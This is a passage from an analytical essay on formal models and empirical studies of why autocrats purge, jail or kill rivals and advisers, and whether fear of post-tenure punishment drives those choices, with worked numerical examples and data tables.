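The value of power, Y, has the opposite effect on the same ruler. If Y doubles, so does the threshold, and D has to exceed about 13.2 before mutual sparing can last. In the simple rule, only the sum of B and F matters. In the killing game, a ruler has more reason to commit his first execution when the prize is larger, and less reason when killers are punished more harshly.

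The 2005 paper has a more general version of this result, in which the record is a running count of executions. Egorov and Sonin define "maximum patience" as the largest number of killings a ruler can commit while keeping some chance of mercy after a fall. This number rises with D and μ and falls with Y. They also rule out equilibria in which a ruler makes himself safer by killing more because, they argue, anyone can pretend to be bloody by killing someone, but it is hard to pretend to be lenient.

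The game also complicates comparisons between countries. In the world where everyone kills, rulers kill because their successors would kill them, and successors kill because a ruler who came back would kill them. Killing and danger would then appear together in the records even though neither came first. Finding more executions in countries where fallen rulers usually die would not show that raising the danger to fallen rulers in a peaceful country would increase executions there, and it might even reduce them.

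A shift from killing defeated rivals to sparing them requires everyone's expectations to change at once, because a ruler who is merciful alone does so badly. Law may help. Egorov and Sonin cite the proclamation of Telipinu, a Hittite king who complained of too many revolts and civil wars. Telipinu decreed that nobles should be executed only after a trial before the council of the realm, never in secret, and that a traitor's innocent relatives should keep their lives and property. Egorov and Sonin interpret the ban on secret killings as an attempt to stop nobles from revolting out of fear, and argue that protecting families removed relatives' reason to join a revolt. The proclamation is good evidence that Telipinu had noticed the problem, but not that his law solved it.

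### The commitment problem between rivals

The political scientist Alexandre Debs built a model in which a deposed leader's inability to make believable promises is enough to get him killed, whatever his reputation. This is the commitment problem that Goemans described.

Debs's model has one leader and several factions. The leader first decides whether to democratise. The players then decide whether he leaves office and, if he does, whether to eliminate him. Finally, the survivors divide a dollar, which represents the benefits of power. A fallen leader capable of violence threatens the others at this last step.

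Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ruler holds a dollar, that a fallen general could use his remaining troops to seize 30 cents of it, and that killing him would cost the ruler 10 cents. The ruler keeps 90 cents by killing the general and 70 by letting him live. If the general promised to take only 5 cents and kept his word, the ruler would have 95 cents and the general would live, which is better for both than a killing. But once the general is safe, he can still use his troops to take the 30 cents. The ruler expects this and kills him. A fallen civilian who could seize only 5 cents would survive without promising anything, because killing him would cost the ruler more than he could take.

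The new ruler kills the general because the general is strong enough to threaten him. If the general hands over his troops, the new ruler has less reason to kill him. But this creates a commitment problem, because the general can no longer make the new ruler keep any promise about his money or freedom. Albertus and Menaldo point out that many researchers have similarly doubted the value of pacts between dictators and their democratic successors, because nobody could enforce them after the handover. Exile avoids some of this difficulty when the host keeps the fallen ruler out of politics, as Saudi Arabia did with Ben Ali.

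Debs concludes from this model that leaders with a greater capacity for violence are more likely to lose office in a dictatorship, more likely to die when they do, and more likely to democratise. In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), Debs explains the last point by arguing that elections make military skill less important in contests for office. A retired general is a dangerous rival to another general, but much less dangerous to an elected politician. Military dictators therefore have a particular reason to hand over to a democracy.

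The figures fit the model fairly well. According to Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?*, Debs counted 203 military dictators who lost power to another autocrat between 1946 and 2004, and their successors killed 28 of them, or 14%. Successors killed 21 of 275 other dictators, or 8%. If the two groups had faced the same risk, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. After transitions to democracy, none of the 51 military or 45 other dictators was killed. At the average rate for transitions to another autocrat, about ten of them would have been.

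The death rate of zero is less reliable than it looks. The match between regime types and Archigos fates described earlier gave a death rate of 6% when a democracy followed, so Debs must have counted different transitions or different deaths. Rulers who hand over power to democracies may also be those who could bargain for their safety. The gap between military and other dictators may have a simpler cause. Fellow officers tend to remove military rulers by armed coup, and people are shot in coups even when no one has considered whether the ruler might return to power.

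Debs's model matters for explaining purges mainly because, in it, a frightened ruler can change the kind of successor he will have instead of killing his rivals. According to Chicago Policy Review, Debs's examples are Colonel Ramaema of Lesotho, General Álvarez of Uruguay and General Namphy of Haiti, who stepped down and opened the way to democracy. A ruler with a high F and a safe way out may therefore purge less than one with a moderate F and no safe way out.

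### Repression and the choice of advisers

Neither model deals much with the ministers and generals who serve a ruler. Egorov and Sonin added them in a 2023 model they call a theory of degenerate autocracy, which combines a simplified killing game with a ruler's choice of advisers.

In the simplified game a ruler's record is either clean or bloody, and players may also die of natural causes. What Egorov and Sonin call repression is in effect execution, because a repressed rival never returns. A ruler with a bloody record always kills the loser. A winner with a clean record kills a loser with a bloody one, unless the loser is likely enough to die soon anyway. When both records are clean, killing is always an equilibrium. Mutual sparing can be one too, and it holds under a wider range of conditions when dying is worse for the players and new challengers appear sooner. There are also mixed equilibria,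 in which rulers spare one another until somebody kills and starts a run of executions.

Natural death can end such a run by leaving two players with clean records. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov suggests that China's former practice of changing its president after about a decade had a similar effect by starting the process over.

The part about advisers works like this. In any period the ruler may be vulnerable, with probability q. If he is, he survives a challenge only by adopting a costly safe policy. He cannot tell whether he is vulnerable, so he relies on an adviser, whose competence θ is the probability of reading the situation correctly. An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler and collect a wage w. Or he can say that all is well. If the ruler then falls, the challenger rewards the adviser with R, and if the ruler survives, he punishes him by π.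 In the latest version of the model, from March 2026, Egorov and Sonin show that the adviser lies when

R > w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ).

Suppose q = 0.3, w = 1 and π = 4. An adviser with θ = 0.9 who sees danger is 79% sure that it is real, and he betrays the ruler for any reward above 2.3. An adviser with θ = 0.6 is 39% sure, and he betrays the ruler only for a reward above 8.8. The less perceptive adviser is more loyal because he is less confident that the ruler will fall.

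A ruler who has killed his rivals expects to die if he loses power, so he has more at stake in each challenge and chooses a less able adviser. With a council of two advisers, each needs a larger reward to betray him, so the ruler can risk appointing more able ones, but he still chooses less able advisers when the stakes are higher. Fear of punishment gives a ruler a reason to replace an able minister who has done nothing wrong, much as Xenophon's Hiero said tyrants fear the wise.

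Egorov and Sonin go further and write that dull advisers raise the probability of a fatal mistake. If that means a mistake that loses the ruler his office, their formal results do not support the claim. In the 2023 version, the chance of losing a given challenge rises with the adviser's competence, because able advisers betray more often, while dull ones raise false alarms that lead to needless and burdensome precautions. The later version does not support the claim either, because a ruler with more to lose will not pick an adviser who makes losing more likely when he could keep the one he had. Egorov and Sonin explain disasters such as the invasion of Ukraine with a looser argument that advisers chosen for loyalty also give bad advice on matters unrelated to treason. This is plausible, but it is not part of their formal model.

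The model supports a link between fear and purges, but it covers only mild purges, in which the adviser loses his post or never gets it. In the model, the ruler punishes an adviser only after a betrayal and cannot kill an able adviser in advance to prevent a future one.

### How the assumptions compare with real courts

The killing game assumes that everyone knows everyone else's record. Real rulers stage accidents, blame the secret police or let a prisoner die of neglect, and a ruler who can hide a killing removes a rival without gaining a reputation for killing. Egorov and Sonin reply that uncertainty about a ruler's character would leave the model's dynamics much the same. Suppose people believe that one ruler in five is gentle, meaning he would never kill a loser, and that the others kill losers half the time. After a ruler has spared one loser, the chance that he is gentle rises to a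 third, and after two it rises to a half. One known execution reduces that chance to zero. Rulers who are willing to kill would then have a reason to spare rivals to look gentle.

A ruler also has to guess what his rivals intend, and the rest of the elite has to guess whether he was right. Egorov and Sonin open their 2005 paper with a complaint that Suetonius attributes to the emperor Domitian: nobody believes a ruler has discovered a conspiracy unless he is killed. An official who thinks the ruler executed a real plotter may feel safe, but one who thinks the victim was innocent learns that being innocent won't protect him.

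The game includes no such official. The ruler faces one rival at a time, and new challengers appear at a fixed rate whatever he does. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that a cruel reputation might deter some contenders and leave only the stronger ones, with an unclear effect on how long the ruler lasts. It might also create challengers, as it did when Macías murdered his ministers and frightened Obiang into a coup. In the numerical example with D = 5, always killing is worth 6.0 if new challengers appear with probability 0.1. If fear among the elite doubles that probability, the value falls to 3.7, below the 5.6 from mutual sparing.

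The game also makes every spared loser attack again at once. Some fallen rulers do return. Egorov and Sonin count 54 leaders of nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of whom held office more than once, including Santa Anna, who returned at least five times. In the communist world, Gomułka, Kádár and Deng Xiaoping regained power. But only about one in nine of the exiles whom Kubota and colleagues followed from 1970 onwards became head of state again. A winner who expects his rival to stay in exile has less reason to kill him than a player in the game does.

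These models are hardest to extend from defeated rivals to the people whom rulers purge. A defeated rival has already shown that he will fight, but a general who has never rebelled may be loyal, cautious, or waiting for a chance.

In the same example, now let r be the chance that a particular general attacks in the next period. For a ruler whom any successor will kill, the gain from killing the general now instead of waiting a period is βp(r − μ)(A + D). With D = 5, the gain is 3.6 when r = 1, as for the defeated rival in the original game, and 0.4 when r = 0.2. The ruler loses by killing a general who is less likely to attack than his replacement would be. A ruler with a clean record has even less reason to kill the general, because he would also give up his own hope of mercy.

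If the general thinks the ruler's estimate of r is high enough to make killing him worthwhile, he has a reason to strike first, which raises r. He cannot credibly promise to stay loyal, and the ruler cannot credibly promise to leave him alone, so each may attack out of fear of the other although both would prefer peace. The killing game cannot represent this, because its players fight in every period that has a challenger, regardless of what they fear. Sudduth's model, by contrast, covers serving officers, who may launch a coup when they see a purge coming.

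## Records of whom rulers purge, when and how

A ruler most needs to remove the generals who could overthrow him, but they are also the most able to fight back. When President Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his military chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, in 1998, Mané and his supporters promptly rebelled. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe a similar case in Niger, where President Mohamed Bazoum decided at a cabinet meeting in July 2023 to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani. Tchiani overthrew him two days later.

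Many political scientists have argued that rulers purge when the threat of a coup is highest, because that is when they most need to. Sudduth argues instead that rulers wait until the elite is briefly too weak to resist. Other scholars, including Milan Svolik, hold that rulers get away with purges by keeping them secret. But rulers often purge people publicly to warn everyone else, as when Kim Jong Un dismissed his uncle in front of a party meeting.

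How well fear explains purges depends on when rulers carry them out. A purge when the ruler is most threatened is a sign that he feared losing power then, but rulers who purge when the elite is weak are relatively safe, so any fear behind the purge must be of a danger they expect later.

### A model of purging a weak elite

Sudduth's model has two periods and two players, a ruler and an elite that acts as one.

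1. The ruler chooses how hard to purge the elite. This is c, which can be zero or any positive number. Any purge costs him k.
2. The elite sees the purge and either stages a coup at once, which succeeds with probability p1, or waits.
3. If the elite waits, the purge takes effect. A coup in the second period would have succeeded with probability p2, but now succeeds with probability p2/(1 + c).
4. The ruler offers the elite a share of the benefits of power, which add up to 1. The elite accepts the offer or stages a coup.

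The winner of a coup gets π, which is less than 1 because fighting destroys some of the benefits, and the loser gets nothing. The elite's strength can also change between periods for reasons unrelated to the purge, such as a recession or a foreign threat, so p1 and p2 may differ.

Suppose p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.5 and π = 0.8, so the elite is weak now but expects to recover. Without a purge, the elite could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from a coup in the second period, and the ruler would have to offer it that much to prevent one. A purge cuts this to 0.40/(1 + c). A coup in the first period would give the elite only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so it tolerates a purge as long as 0.40/(1 + c) is at least 0.16. This holds up to c = 1.5, or in general up to c = p2/p1 − 1.

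If the ruler purges, he stops once the elite's chance of a successful coup in the second period has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. This lowers the elite's share from 0.40 to 0.16. The ruler gains the difference of 0.24, so he purges only if he loses no more than that by carrying out the purge.

The elite tolerates this because the purge takes away only strength it had expected to regain. A stronger elite tolerates less. If p1 were 0.4, the ruler could purge only up to c = 0.25, which would cut the elite's share to 0.32. If p1 were above 0.5, the elite would know it was about to weaken and would stage a coup at once, even if the ruler left it alone.

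### Adding a punishment for fallen rulers

In the model, a ruler who loses power gets nothing and isn't punished. If he also suffered a punishment F, the elite's choices would stay the same, because the elite doesn't bear F. The elite would still accept 0.40/(1 + c) in the second period and tolerate a purge up to c = 1.5.

The ruler's choices also stay the same. With F = 0, a purge of c = 1.5 leaves him with 0.84, before subtracting the cost of the purge. A harsher purge provokes a coup, which he survives 80% of the time, and leaves him with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average. Adding F lowers the 0.64 to 0.64 − 0.2F, which only worsens an option he had already rejected. The 0.84 doesn't change, because no coup happens and he never suffers F. F also gives him no reason to change his second-period offer, since he already preferred to keep the peace.

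A ruler who expects to be shot after losing power therefore purges just as much as one who expects a pension. When p1 is greater than p2, a coup happens and F makes the ruler worse off, but the elite attacks no matter what he does, so he still has no reason to purge.

This result depends on everyone knowing the elite's strength, which lets the ruler stop just short of provoking a coup, but real rulers make mistakes. If bargaining in the second period breaks down one time in ten and ends in a coup, the ruler's chance of falling is 5% (0.1 × 0.5) without a purge and 2% with a purge of c = 1.5. The most he would give up for the purge rises from 0.24 to 0.24 + 0.03F, so fear now gives him more reason to purge.

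He may also misjudge how much the elite will tolerate. If one purge in ten provokes an immediate coup, his total chance of falling after a purge is 3.8%, still below 5%. If one in five does, it is 5.6%, and a ruler with more to fear has less reason to purge. The effect of fear changes direction at one purge in six. A fearful ruler has reason to choose whatever makes a fall least likely, which may be to leave a dangerous general in place.

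### Testing when rulers purge

To test the theory, Sudduth needed to identify times when an elite was temporarily weak. She argues that an elite is weak just after a successful coup. Officers usually can't tell who would join a plot, but a coup shows that enough armed men support the new ruler, and waverers conclude that a second coup would fail. The information goes out of date as loyalties change, and the elite recovers.

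In Sudan, for example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and a few months later dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, later organised a coup of his own, but other officers refused to join it. Nimeiry's forces defeated the plotters and executed them.

Sudduth used news reports to record military purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The victims were officers, or ministers in charge of the armed forces and police. She counted a removal as a purge if the victim was a popular rival, had criticised the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. She left out officers whom a new ruler punished for fighting against him during the coup. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years.

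Compared with rulers who had come to power in other ways, rulers who had taken power by a coup had about a third the odds of losing it to another coup in their first year, and about three times the odds of purging officers. By the fifth year, the difference in coup risk had almost disappeared, and their odds of purging were only about one and a half times as high. Rulers who had not come to power by a coup, by contrast, were most at risk at the start, when they purged least. This is hard to explain if rulers purge in response to the threat of a coup.

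Even when Sudduth excluded people removed for their ties to the old government, the odds of a purge in the first year were about 2.4 times as high for rulers who had taken power by a coup. Sudduth argues that the difference isn't simply due to coup leaders being more violent, because a violent character would keep them purging throughout their rule, whereas the difference faded after a few years.

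Fear of punishment doesn't explain why the purges come so early either. Goemans's estimates suggest that an autocrat who seized power is more likely than others to lose it irregularly, so he has more to fear, which might explain why he uses the opportunity to purge. But he presumably has about as much to fear in his sixth year as in his first, and more if he has made enemies in between.

In a more general test, Sudduth estimated each ruler's risk of losing power to a coup in a given year and compared it with the usual risk in that country. When the risk was one percentage point lower than usual, the odds of a purge were about 8% to 11% higher, depending on how she estimated the risk. Rulers also removed more senior officers when the risk was low. Countries where coups were usually more likely had fewer purges. This test partly repeats the earlier one, because the estimates of coup risk depend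 on how the ruler came to power and how long ago.

Failed coups fit both views, because a failed coup shows a ruler that someone wants to remove him but also shows everyone else that he can win. Rulers who had survived one had about twice the odds of purging officers. *The Morning After* (Bokobza and colleagues, 2022) examined what rulers did to their cabinets after failed coups. According to *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023), it found that rulers were more likely to remove senior ministers and those in strategic posts, such as defence, and tended to keep loyal and long-serving ones. Some of the removed ministers may have taken part in the plot. But if rulers had been concerned only with guilt, rank should have mattered less, so at least some of these removals were probably preventive.

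### Removing the people who helped them to power

The clearest evidence that rulers purge preventively is how they treat their fellow plotters. Goldring and Matthews followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all set up after coups that replaced a whole regime. They recorded who had played a leading part in the coup and whom the new ruler later expelled from every position of power.

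Among members with a background in the armed forces or security services, rulers purged 14 of the 82 leading plotters (17%) but only 4 of the other 114 (3.5%). In the extended killing game, a ruler gains from removing a general only if the general is more likely to attack than his replacement. Both groups commanded armed men, but the plotters had already staged a coup, which is good evidence that they were more likely to attack. The difference remained when Goldring and Matthews compared members under the same ruler, though the statistical evidence for it was modest.

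Iraq shows why rulers purge capable rivals, and that doing so may not keep them in power. General Hardan al-Tikriti helped lead the coup that brought Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr to power in 1968, and became defence minister. Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting against him. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and later exiled him. A year after that, an assassin killed al-Tikriti in Kuwait. Salih Ammash, another leader of the coup, went abroad as an ambassador. Al-Bakr had removed the men who had proved they could overthrow a ruler, but Saddam forced him out in 1979.

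Among civilians, rulers purged only one of the nine leading plotters in the data, compared with 12 of the other 84. Goldring and Matthews had expected rulers to purge civilian plotters most of all, because these plotters had shown they were willing to rebel and the ruler depended on them less for his security. Five of the nine belonged to the Czechoslovak Communist Party, whose seizure of power in 1948 was unusually civilian. Sparing a civilian could still be a mistake, as when Nur Muhammad Taraki of Afghanistan did not purge his fellow plotter Hafizullah Amin, who had him killed.

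These results support the claim that rulers remove people preventively, but they don't show that rulers kill people preventively. Goldring and Matthews did not compare what happened to the plotters after their expulsion. The best evidence on that is in their earlier study.

### Why rulers often jail their most dangerous colleagues

Goldring and Matthews' earlier data cover sixteen ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020. The two researchers use "first generation" for people who already belonged to the ruling body when the regime began. These members were more dangerous to the ruler than people he promoted later, because they had bargained for their posts instead of receiving them as a favour and had filled their ministries with their own followers. Many had also conspired together and knew whom they could trust.

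| | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 (32%) | 45 (11%) |
| *Fate of those purged:* | | |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Prison | 23 | 8 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

Rulers purged founding members three times as often as later ones but rarely killed the founders. They executed 2 of the 46 purged founding members (4%) and 20 of the 45 purged later members (44%). The difference is about as large after allowing for age and military background. For a purged civilian of average age, Goldring and Matthews estimate the chance of execution at about 3% for a founding member and 44% for a later one.

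One explanation for why rulers imprison rivals is that the alternatives have disadvantages. A rival who goes free can organise a coup, as Nito Alves did in Angola. A rival in exile can campaign from abroad, as Trotsky did when he attacked Stalin in books and speeches and gave communists who distrusted Stalin another leader to follow. Killing a popular rival may make him a martyr and frighten the rest of the elite into moving against the ruler first. Prison separates a rival from his followers, who have to find new patrons, and leaves open the possibility of a pardon. After Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the communist bloc in 1948, Sreten Žujović was the only member of Tito's Politburo who dared to challenge Tito. Tito imprisoned him, and the opposition within the party leadership ended.

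The evidence that rulers avoid executing founding members is stronger than the evidence that they prefer to imprison them. Goldring and Matthews found that founding members were clearly more likely than later members to be imprisoned rather than executed. The evidence was weaker when they compared prison with no further punishment, and they found no clear difference between prison and exile.

The data also miss some executions because they record only the worst punishment within three years of a person's leaving the ruling body. Stalin removed Grigory Zinoviev from the Politburo in 1926 and had him shot in 1936, so Zinoviev is not counted as executed. But it would take many such cases to close the gap, since even if four more of the 46 founding members had been killed later, the share executed would be only 13%.

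The same ruler often treated his colleagues very differently, and fear of what awaits him after losing power probably doesn't explain why, since that fate is much the same whichever colleague he is thinking of purging. If he jails one and shoots another, the more likely reason is how dangerous each man is, or how much trouble his death would cause. In the simple rule, d and k differ between the two victims while F stays the same. Fear might still explain why one ruler kills more often than another, but the founding members' fates suggest that it isn't the main factor in which victims die.

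Another possible reason for the pattern is that rulers purged more of the later members after securing their power, when killing was less risky. *Purging Militaries* (Sudduth 2021) provides some support for this. It extends the record to 1,007 military purges and covers 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. A purge counts as violent if it involved arresting, jailing or killing officers. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge, and a few did so often. Violent purges were much more common among former officers and rebels who had ruled for more than ten years.

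Perhaps such rulers had to build up their power before they could use violence against their own officers. Or perhaps they were strong enough from the beginning, and that strength also kept them in office. Either way, insecure new rulers did not carry out most of the violent purges. Fear could still contribute to the pattern, because a ruler who has been killing for years may expect a worse fate than a newcomer. The data can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that he has less reason to fear retaliation.

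The list of leaders with more than seven purges includes Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein, but also Deng Xiaoping and Boris Yeltsin, who both retired unpunished. About half of the leaders on the list ran regimes that scholars classify as personalist.

### Whether purges make rulers safer

Preventive purges make sense only if they reduce a ruler's risk of losing power, and findings on whether they do are mixed. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) found that purges were associated with a higher risk of a coup. They studied 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004, a period in which coups removed 134 leaders. They argue that violence against insiders makes the survivors think they may be next, so some of them come to see a coup as a last resort to protect themselves.

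Rulers might purge because they sense a coup coming, in which case the danger would cause the purge. To reduce this problem, Bove and Rivera also looked at purges in earlier years. The risk of a coup was still higher two or three years after a purge, but the result for one year after was not statistically significant. That is a little odd if fear is the cause, since the survivors should be most afraid soon after a purge. A more serious problem is that their data include the jailing or execution of opponents both inside and outside the regime, so some of these "purges" were attacks on dissidents who had never been part of the elite.

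Sudduth reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that military purges in the previous three years reduced the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the ruler by nearly 13%. Purged officers lose their commands, their access to meetings and their ability to reward followers, and former friends avoid them for fear of guilt by association. In Sudduth's 2016 analysis, by contrast, purges were associated with a slightly higher risk of losing power to a coup, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

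Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since Sudduth also counts dismissals and demotions, but only of people connected with the armed forces. Her figure may also reflect how weak the elite was at the time of a purge more than any effect of the purge.

China's recent purges fit her theory well but show how little outsiders can learn about a ruler's motives. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, was under investigation for unspecified violations of law and political discipline. By then Xi Jinping had removed five of the six generals who had served since 2022 on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Xi had promoted many of the officers he later purged.

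Sudduth says it is unclear why Xi purged Zhang, whom observers had regarded as a close ally, but she points out that a respected general with combat experience can build a following if he stays in a powerful post, even if he has shown no disloyalty. The removals may also hurt Xi, because Zhang and another purged general, Liu Zhenli, were among the few Chinese commanders who had fought in a war.

Fear of punishment is harder to assess. Xi's two immediate predecessors retired unpunished, which suggests he has little to fear, but he might expect worse treatment because he has imprisoned so many powerful people. The official announcement gives no evidence either way.

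### Moving people instead of removing them

A ruler can also keep the elite weak by moving its members from one post to another. Alexander Lukashenko had eight heads of the security police in Belarus between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and the others became ambassadors, heads of state companies, secretaries of the Security Council or, in one case, defence minister. None stayed long enough to build a base for challenging Lukashenko, but each could expect another good job.

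Baturo and Olar compared reshuffles with dismissals in the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020. They found that a leader's chance of losing office in a given year rose from 6.5% at the lowest rate of dismissals to about 23.5% at the highest. As the rate of reshuffles rose, the chance fell from 12% to 4%. Dismissals also made coup attempts more likely, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, while reshuffles had no clear effect on coup attempts.

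These figures compare extremes. The highest dismissal rate means replacing an entire cabinet in one year, whereas the average ruler dismissed about 22% of ministers a year. Rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed about 18% a year, and the rest dismissed 32%.

The figures may also partly reflect how Baturo and Olar defined a reshuffle. They counted a minister as reshuffled if he left the cabinet and later returned, even if he was in prison in between. Mobutu of Zaire arrested his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, in 1977. A court sentenced Nguza to death, but by 1979 he was foreign minister again. Under a ruler who falls quickly, few dismissed ministers have time to return, so this rule could make reshuffles look safer than they are. Their main results did not change when Baturo and Olar counted such ministers as dismissed instead.

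Another possibility is that struggling rulers dismiss more ministers, so Baturo and Olar controlled for protests, economic growth and failed coups. They also checked whether dismissals predicted leaders' deaths from natural causes in office, which a purge should not affect, and found that they did not. This makes it less likely that some hidden difference between rulers explains the result, but it can't rule out that rulers dismissed ministers because they saw trouble coming before it appeared in any statistics.

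Dismissals were associated with a higher risk that the ruler would lose office, except after a failed coup. A ruler who has just defeated a plot may need to remove some people, and the rest of the elite may understand why. In quieter times, loyal ministers could take the same dismissals as a sign that loyalty won't protect them.

If Baturo and Olar are right, a frightened ruler should usually reshuffle the elite instead of purging it. So even if fear makes rulers try harder to stay in power, they won't necessarily purge. The study covers cabinet posts, not executions, so it doesn't show that killing a particular general never helps.

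### A direct test of fear and purges

These studies measure coup risk, the victims' backgrounds or the effect of purges on survival. None measures what the ruler expected to happen to him after losing power, so none tests whether expecting a worse fate leads rulers to purge more often or to kill more of the people they purge.

Comparing types of regime is a poor substitute. In Sudduth's data, monarchs' odds of purging officers were about a third of civilian dictators'. Rulers with a military background purged more often than others in *Purging Militaries*, and Debs found they were also more likely to be killed after losing power to another autocrat. But a former general may purge officers because he knows which are dangerous, and a king may have less need to purge because few generals can claim a throne. Among leaders who had purged at least once, the difference between those with and without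 a military background was much smaller.

Much of the data for a better test already exists. The list of leaders in *Purging Militaries* comes from Archigos, so a researcher could match each ruler's purges with the fates of his predecessors. Counting only the fates they had met before he took power would keep his own purges from affecting this measure of his fear.

"Violent" purges in the dataset include arrests, imprisonment and killings, so someone would have to go through the case descriptions to separate these outcomes. If the test follows Matthews in treating a purge as two decisions, it should measure separately whether rulers with more to fear purge more people and whether they kill a larger share of those they purge.

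Goldring and Matthews' data on sixteen ruling bodies already distinguish execution from prison, but they include only 91 victims, which is too few. Suppose that rulers with safe prospects execute 20% of their victims and rulers with dangerous prospects execute 30%. A study would need about 290 victims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if victims of the same ruler tend to share a fate, as they surely do. The 1,007 military purges might be enough, especially as many of them had several victims.

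The hardest problem would be that countries where fallen rulers die violently may be violent in other ways. Their generals may be more dangerous, their courts weaker and their factions more used to killing. Comparing rulers of the same country would remove some of these differences. But a new ruler whose predecessor was murdered also learns that his officers are capable of murder, which raises his estimate of both the chance of a coup and the harm he would suffer in one.

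A better comparison would use events that changed what a ruler could expect after losing power but did not change the strength of his rivals. For example, a ruler might lose a promised refuge abroad for reasons other than his own killings. If rulers then began to execute generals they would previously have dismissed or jailed, that would be good evidence that fear of punishment leads to killing. If they only moved generals between posts more often, fear would have changed their behaviour without making it deadlier.

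## Whether fear of punishment changes rulers' other decisions

Nobody has directly tested whether fear of punishment drives purges, but researchers have studied whether it affects rulers' other decisions, such as when to make peace, start a war, hold an election or flee the country. If rulers take large risks in those decisions to avoid prison or death, it is more plausible that they also kill rivals for the same reason.

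Some of this research shows only what makes losing power safer, such as a constitution that protects the old regime. These findings concern the size of F. To show that fear changes conduct, researchers also have to find that rulers with a small F behave differently from rulers with a large one.

### Fighting on in a losing war

Goemans argues that the punishment German and Russian leaders expected if they lost power can explain why they kept fighting once they realised they were losing the First World War, and that the chance of losing office alone cannot.

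A ruler in this position has to compare his fate after a modest defeat with his fate after a disastrous one. Suppose that B = 10 and F = 20, that he can accept poor terms now or fight on with a 20% chance of victory, and that he will lose power after any defeat. Fighting on is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14. If he could retire safely after a modest defeat, accepting poor terms would be worth 0, so he would make peace. If his enemies at home would punish him just as harshly after a modest defeat, poor terms would be worth −20, and he would do better to fight on, because further defeats might ruin his country but couldn't make his own punishment much worse.

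The second ruler gains 6 by fighting on, which is 0.2(B + F). A ruler who would lose power after any defeat but would never face punishment would still gain 0.2 × 10 = 2. So a leader who continues a losing war may fear prison or just want to keep his office.

Some of these leaders had good reason to be afraid. Nicholas II lost his throne in the revolution of March 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him sixteen months later. Wilhelm II escaped to the Netherlands in November 1918 and lived there until his death in 1941. But governments also fight on because they hope for a late victory, refuse to give up their war aims, or dread what the enemy would do to the country. With only two governments to compare, researchers can't separate these motives without good evidence of what the leaders were thinking.

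The timing also differs from that of most purges. A leader who is losing a war expects to fall soon, whereas in Sudduth's account rulers purge when the elite is weak and they are unlikely to fall. Even if Goemans is right about the war, and fear makes rulers gamble when they expect to lose power, it may not make fairly secure rulers kill their rivals.

### Starting a war when a coup threatens

In a 2008 study, Goemans examined how international conflict changes the way leaders lose office, using yearly data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He used a competing-risks analysis to estimate the risks of regular and irregular exit separately. A leader who loses an election drops out of the calculation for irregular exits at that point.

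Leaders who started a crisis or a war had about a third of the usual risk of irregular removal in that year. Losing a war raised that risk about eightfold at first, but had no clear effect on regular exits. When Goemans combined all kinds of exit, as earlier researchers had done, the increase was only twofold.

The table gives the estimated chance that a leader who came to power irregularly will also lose it irregularly within five years. Mixed regimes are those between autocracy and democracy.

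| What the leader did in the first year | Autocracy | Mixed regime | Parliamentary democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at peace | 21% | 33% | 8% |
| Started a crisis and won | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Started a crisis and lost | 24% | 37% | 9% |
| Started a war and lost | 43% | 62% | 19% |

An autocrat who starts a crisis and wins cuts his risk from 21% to 12%, and a draw lowers it almost as much. If the only other outcome were a lost war, starting a crisis would make him safer as long as the chance of losing a war was below about 29%. The danger of defeat is better established than the benefit of victory, because the estimates for victory in war are very imprecise.

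Political scientists had long suspected that leaders start conflicts to escape trouble at home, but the evidence was mixed. Goemans suggests that this is because starting a conflict is a worthwhile gamble only for leaders who fear irregular removal. A leader who expects to lose an election and retire has little to gain from a conflict, and losing a war could expose him to a coup.

Leaders choose their wars, which makes the estimates hard to interpret. If a ruler starts a conflict because his army is loyal, that loyalty explains both the conflict and his survival. If he starts one because a coup is close, the estimates understate how much the conflict protects him. Goemans tested a simple version of this problem. If leaders avoided wars whose loss would endanger them, defeat should have little connection to irregular removal, but the connection is strong. Goemans accepts that leaders' expectations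 about their exit may still affect which wars they start, but does not estimate a model that allows for this. Such a model would need at least three linked equations.

The method also assumes that the risks of regular and irregular exit are independent. Goemans's statistical tests supported this assumption, but it is doubtful in some cases. For example, a president who hears that officers are plotting against him may resign before they act, which turns a likely irregular exit into a regular one.

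The study measures how conflict changes a leader's chance of a fall, which is d in the simple rule. Rulers who expect a worse punishment have a reason to gamble on war, but the study doesn't test whether they start more conflicts than others. This limitation matters more for explaining purges.

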